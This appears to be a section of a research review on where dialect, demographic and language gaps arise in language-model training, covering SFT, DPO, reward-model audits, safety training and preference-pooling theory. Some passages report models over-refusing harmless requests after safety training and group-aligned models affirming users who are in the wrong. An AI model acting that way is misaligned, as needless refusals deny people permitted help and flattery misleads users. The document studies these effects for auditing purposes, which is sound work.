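In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 10 open model lines through their training stages. They wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and in six other varieties, including British English, African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They measured how far the replies moved toward the user's variety. A score of 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means they didn't differ at all.

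The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.171 for British spelling as a base model, 0.120 after SFT and 0.058 after DPO. It scored 0.022 for African American English as a base model and almost zero after SFT. The base model already matched prestigious varieties more than stigmatized ones, so preference training didn't create that ranking.

DPO may still have treated the varieties differently. Kou and colleagues compared how much DPO changed the probability of two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in Standard English. After they adjusted for length and for how likely each reply was before DPO, it favored matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all 10 model lines. An audit of the replies alone would miss this, because the tuned models answered nearly everyone in Standard English.

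However, the researchers chose that test after registering their plan. The planned analysis pointed the same way in nine of the 10 lines, but its interval excluded zero in only two. Their prediction that the split between prestigious and stigmatized varieties would grow during preference training also failed. A reply in the user's dialect isn't necessarily better, and Kou and colleagues say that is for the dialect's speakers to decide.

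In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) looked for causes that precede preference training. One possible cause is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model reads it. Tokenizers used about 0.07 more tokens per word for African American English than for matching standard text. Elle had nine models read reasoning questions one character at a time, which bypasses the usual splits. The accuracy gap between the dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. The way the tokenizer splits a prompt therefore doesn't explain the gap, although tokenization could have affected what the models learned in training.

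Elle also calculated how training a base model on individual texts would change its weights. A text and its dialect version would push the weights in less similar directions than two unrelated standard texts would. Elle concludes that unequal treatment builds up at every stage, including pretraining.

Research on other behavior also points to the stages before preference training. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that SFT generally sets the values a model expresses and that preference training rarely changes them. *The One-Word Census* likewise found that SFT accounted for most of the change in models' word choices. But values and word choices don't show how well a model serves its users. Kou and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Ryan and colleagues in which preference tuning created disparities between dialects. An auditor shouldn't assume that gaps in different models arose at the same training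 stage.

Comparing a model before and after tuning can also show that two similar gaps arose in different ways. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Democrats gained more from tuning than Republicans, and women gained more than men. The models already matched Democrats' opinions better than Republicans' before tuning, but women started behind men and overtook them. The final scores alone would show both groups ahead, but not that tuning had reversed one of the gaps. Each group had its own tuned model, though, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when developers pool everyone's preferences.

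Berber and Oğuztüzün (2026), in *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, did pool preferences, using simulated people. They created 5,000 "villagers" with traits based on US census data and personality studies, and collected 10 preferences from each about responses to everyday problems. They tuned Llama 3 8B on all 50,000 preferences with DPO. A judge model scored from 0 to 1 how well the responses before and after tuning matched each villager's choices.

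More educated villagers gained more (p < 0.001), but each step up in education added only 0.0008 to the gain. The type of problem mattered far more, with the gain 0.075 smaller for social problems than for financial ones. The starting model had already been through instruction and preference training, so the experiment measures the effect of an extra round. The same Llama model served as judge, and Berber and Oğuztüzün call for checking the synthetic preferences against human data. Their design is a useful template, but the result is only weak evidence on whether educated people benefit more from real preference training.

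### When only the final model is available

Developers of commercial models rarely release checkpoints. An auditor who has only the base and final models, as with many open models, can measure the combined effect of all the training in between, but can't separate the effect of SFT from that of preference training.

An auditor with only the final model can still check whether it lacks an ability or just doesn't use it by default. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 used African American English features at about 1% of their rate in authentic text. When Kou and colleagues asked for a reply in that variety, the figure rose to 57%. An auditor studying second-language speakers could ask the model to rewrite each prompt in fluent English before answering it. If the gap closes, the model had the knowledge it needed, so missing knowledge from pretraining is a less likely cause. If the gap remains,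 the model may lack the knowledge, or the rewriting may have lost part of the request.

The type of failure also hints at the cause. Needless refusals suggest that safety training caused the gap, while factual errors that appear in only one language suggest too little pretraining text in that language. Neither is conclusive, because SFT examples can also teach a model to refuse, and preference training can reward confident errors.

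Results from open models are a poor substitute for the missing checkpoints. Kou and colleagues also tested five commercial chatbots, which answered Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin, scoring from 0.116 to 0.502, while no tuned open model scored above 0.046. An outside auditor will therefore often have to report a gap without knowing its cause. The developer could settle the question by publishing each group's results at every training stage, without releasing the checkpoints.

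### Auditing the reward model

An auditor can examine the reward model to see more directly what preference training encourages. If the reward model scores responses less accurately for one group, tuning may train the language model to give that group worse responses.

Mire and colleagues found that 17 reward models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate on African American Language. They also tested which dialect the models scored higher. When software had translated the texts, all 17 scored mainstream English higher. When people had written the texts, six scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no clear difference. Awkward translation may therefore explain part of the first result. But the human-written texts were mostly social media posts scored without a prompt, which is far from how reward models are normally used. The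 evidence that these models misjudge translated dialect is stronger than the evidence that they score the dialect itself lower.

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested nine reward models on the ratings in PRISM. For each group, they calculated how often a reward model gave the higher score to the response the user preferred. Depending on the reward model, the difference between the best- and worst-matched groups was 8 to 16 percentage points for religion and 1 to 6 points for gender. Differences by religion, ethnicity and location were the most consistent.

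Some of these gaps are probably exaggerated. PRISM has more religious groups than genders, so chance alone tends to produce a larger gap between the highest and lowest religious groups. The significance tests are also based on the number of comparisons instead of the number of people, and some groups may have asked about more divisive subjects.

Two of the study's reward models, RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B, started from the same base model but learned from different preference data. Their gaps by religion were 14.9 and 9.9 points. Li and colleagues conclude that preference data can change how fairly a reward model treats groups, but the evidence would be stronger if the two developers had also used the same training method.

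*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found more agreement between reward models. It compared the scores seven models gave to survey answers with the opinions of different groups of Americans. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They matched people from the South and people with less formal education best. This similarity suggests a shared cause, which could be similar pretraining text or preference data. Adding instructions to favor a particular group did not remove the bias.

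A reward model usually starts as a language model, so a reward-model audit alone can't show that raters caused a gap. The audit also can't show how much of the gap reaches users. To find out, a developer would have to tune the same language model with two different reward models and compare the results.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, changed only the raters. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses from a common pool, then tuned seven models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models tuned on White and Black raters' ratings was 4.7 points.

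This is good evidence that who rates the responses affects the model. It doesn't show that conservatives or Black users got worse service, because GPT-4o mini scored the responses, and its scores for emotional awareness may be closer to those that liberal or White raters would give. In an audit, new people from each group would judge both models instead.

### Safety training

Safety training teaches a model to withhold or moderate harmful answers, but it can also make harmless answers less useful. Developers may do it through SFT, preference training or both, so an auditor should test its effect separately where possible.

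Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared models with and without safety training on harmless requests that sound risky, in English and five other languages. In most cases, safety training reduced usefulness more for users of the other languages than for English speakers. Refusals explained only part of the loss, because the safety-trained models also gave less detailed and less practical answers.

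The pattern did not hold in a controlled check within one model family, where English speakers lost the most usefulness, apparently because safety training had less effect in the other languages. A small loss of usefulness can therefore mean that users are less protected. An auditor should report changes in both usefulness and safety, or a group for whom safety training failed may appear to be the best served.

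### Good on average, bad for a minority

Theory can show when pooling preferences is enough to produce a gap, even with perfect data at every other stage. For the reward model, Chakraborty and colleagues put a lower limit on the distance between the pooled model's parameters and those that would suit a particular group:

distance ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the preference data, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is a limit on the size of the reward model's features. If the group's share falls from 50% to 10% and nothing else changes, the lower limit rises by a factor of 1.8.

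In an experiment with two simulated groups, a reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy when both groups supplied equal amounts of data. When the first group supplied ten times as much data as the second, accuracy for the second group fell to 42.0%, worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first rose from 66.8% to 71.6%.

Other theorists study how much pooling reduces usefulness across all users. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss by distortion, which is the average usefulness of the best possible policy (one mix of responses given to everyone) divided by that of the tuned model. A distortion of 1 means the tuned model is as useful on average as the best policy, and 2 means it is half as useful.

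Choices between responses reveal little about how strongly people feel, which limits what any method can achieve. If each user makes one comparison, the lowest distortion that a method can guarantee in the worst case is

(b/2) × (e^b + 1) / (e^b − 1)

Usefulness runs from 0 to 1, and b is the log-odds that a user picks a response with usefulness 1 over one with usefulness 0. If users pick the more useful one 73% of the time, b is 1 and the limit is 1.08; at 98%, b is 4 and the limit is about 2.1. More consistent choices make the problem worse because a user who nearly always picks the better response gives the same answer whether it is slightly or much better.

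Nash learning, which looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a vote, reaches this limit. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF and DPO can do much worse, depending on which responses people compare.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko et al., 2026) gives a more optimistic result. It proves that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one if the compared responses resemble what the model produced before RLHF. Otherwise, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The two results are compatible because one emphasizes the worst case and the other identifies conditions that avoid it. A developer who collects comparisons on the model's own responses has good reason to expect the more optimistic result to hold for average usefulness.

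Neither result protects a minority. Suppose response A is worth 0.9 to 90% of users and 0.1 to the other 10%, while response B is worth 0.6 to the majority and 0.9 to the minority:

| | Usefulness of A | Usefulness of B | Distortion if everyone gets A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (90%) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Minority (10%) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 |
| Everyone | 0.82 | 0.63 | 1 |

Giving everyone A is the best single policy, so it has a perfect distortion of 1 for the population, but the minority gets only one ninth of the usefulness B would have given it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also distinguishes the total loss that Gölz and colleagues measure from the losses that some groups' preferences impose on others.

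Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the theory to groups. Their method learns a policy that can give different groups different responses, and it guarantees each group the same worst-case limit that Nash learning guarantees the population. Groups can overlap, but the developer must name them in advance and know each user's groups when the model answers. For the same precision, a group with 1% of users still needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as a group with 10%.

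They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with this method. Serving everyone the same mix therefore caused much of that group's loss, at least for coffee.

### Repairs as tests of cause

The coffee experiment shows how to test whether averaging caused a gap. If it did, keeping the groups' preferences separate should shrink the gap. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports such a test in a controlled setting without noise. Separating the groups when training the reward model cut the gap between the best- and worst-aligned groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points, and overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%.

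Averaging therefore probably caused at least part of the gap. The repair removed about 40% of it, and the rest could come from other causes or from imperfect separation. Since accuracy also rose by 21 points, some of the improvement might come from the model being more flexible. A developer could check by dividing the same people into random groups and training on those. If that shrinks the gap just as much, the improvement didn't come from separating real preferences.

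A repair is harder to interpret when it changes several things at once. MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, learns a separate reward model for each group and then tunes the language model to raise the lowest group's score. They tested it on three datasets with preferences simulated by GPT-4. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the tuned model to the starting model when judging for the second group:

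| Dataset | One reward model, 10:1 data | One reward model, equal data | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Second | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Third | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

Balancing the data added 7 to 8 points in every dataset, even with a single reward model. MaxMin-RLHF, which uses separate reward models, added another 2 to 8 points. So much of the second group's loss with 10:1 data came from its small share of the data, and a developer could recover that loss by recruiting more raters from the group or giving its ratings more weight. However, the individual differences are uncertain because there were only 50 test prompts.

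Fixing a gap during preference training also doesn't prove that preference training caused it. Kou and colleagues reran DPO on a small OLMo 2 model after adding pairs in which the preferred reply used African American English or Singlish. Adding up to 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect on features the pairs didn't cover. With 60,000, a third of the training data, the model's replies moved toward the user's variety in all four runs. But base models had barely matched African American English, so DPO was adding something that pretraining hadn't provided.

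The repair also put dialect features into replies to people who had written in Standard English. Kou and colleagues then designed pairs that also penalized overusing dialect or using it with the wrong people. These pairs moved replies toward the user's variety without detectably increasing dialect in replies to users of Standard English.

Side effects can be harder to spot when they appear in a different kind of task. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* tested group-aligned models on 200 posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. All four starting models affirmed the writers less after being aligned with Republicans, and three of the four affirmed them more after being aligned with Democrats. The posts gave little indication of the writers' politics, so the models weren't simply adapting to the person.

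These shifts may reflect opinions the models learned about family and other conflicts, rather than a change in their tendency to please users. The researchers also trained each model only once, so another run might give a different pattern. Still, a developer who fixes a gap by tuning a model toward an underserved group should repeat the original audit for every group and test whether the new model agrees too readily with users who are wrong.
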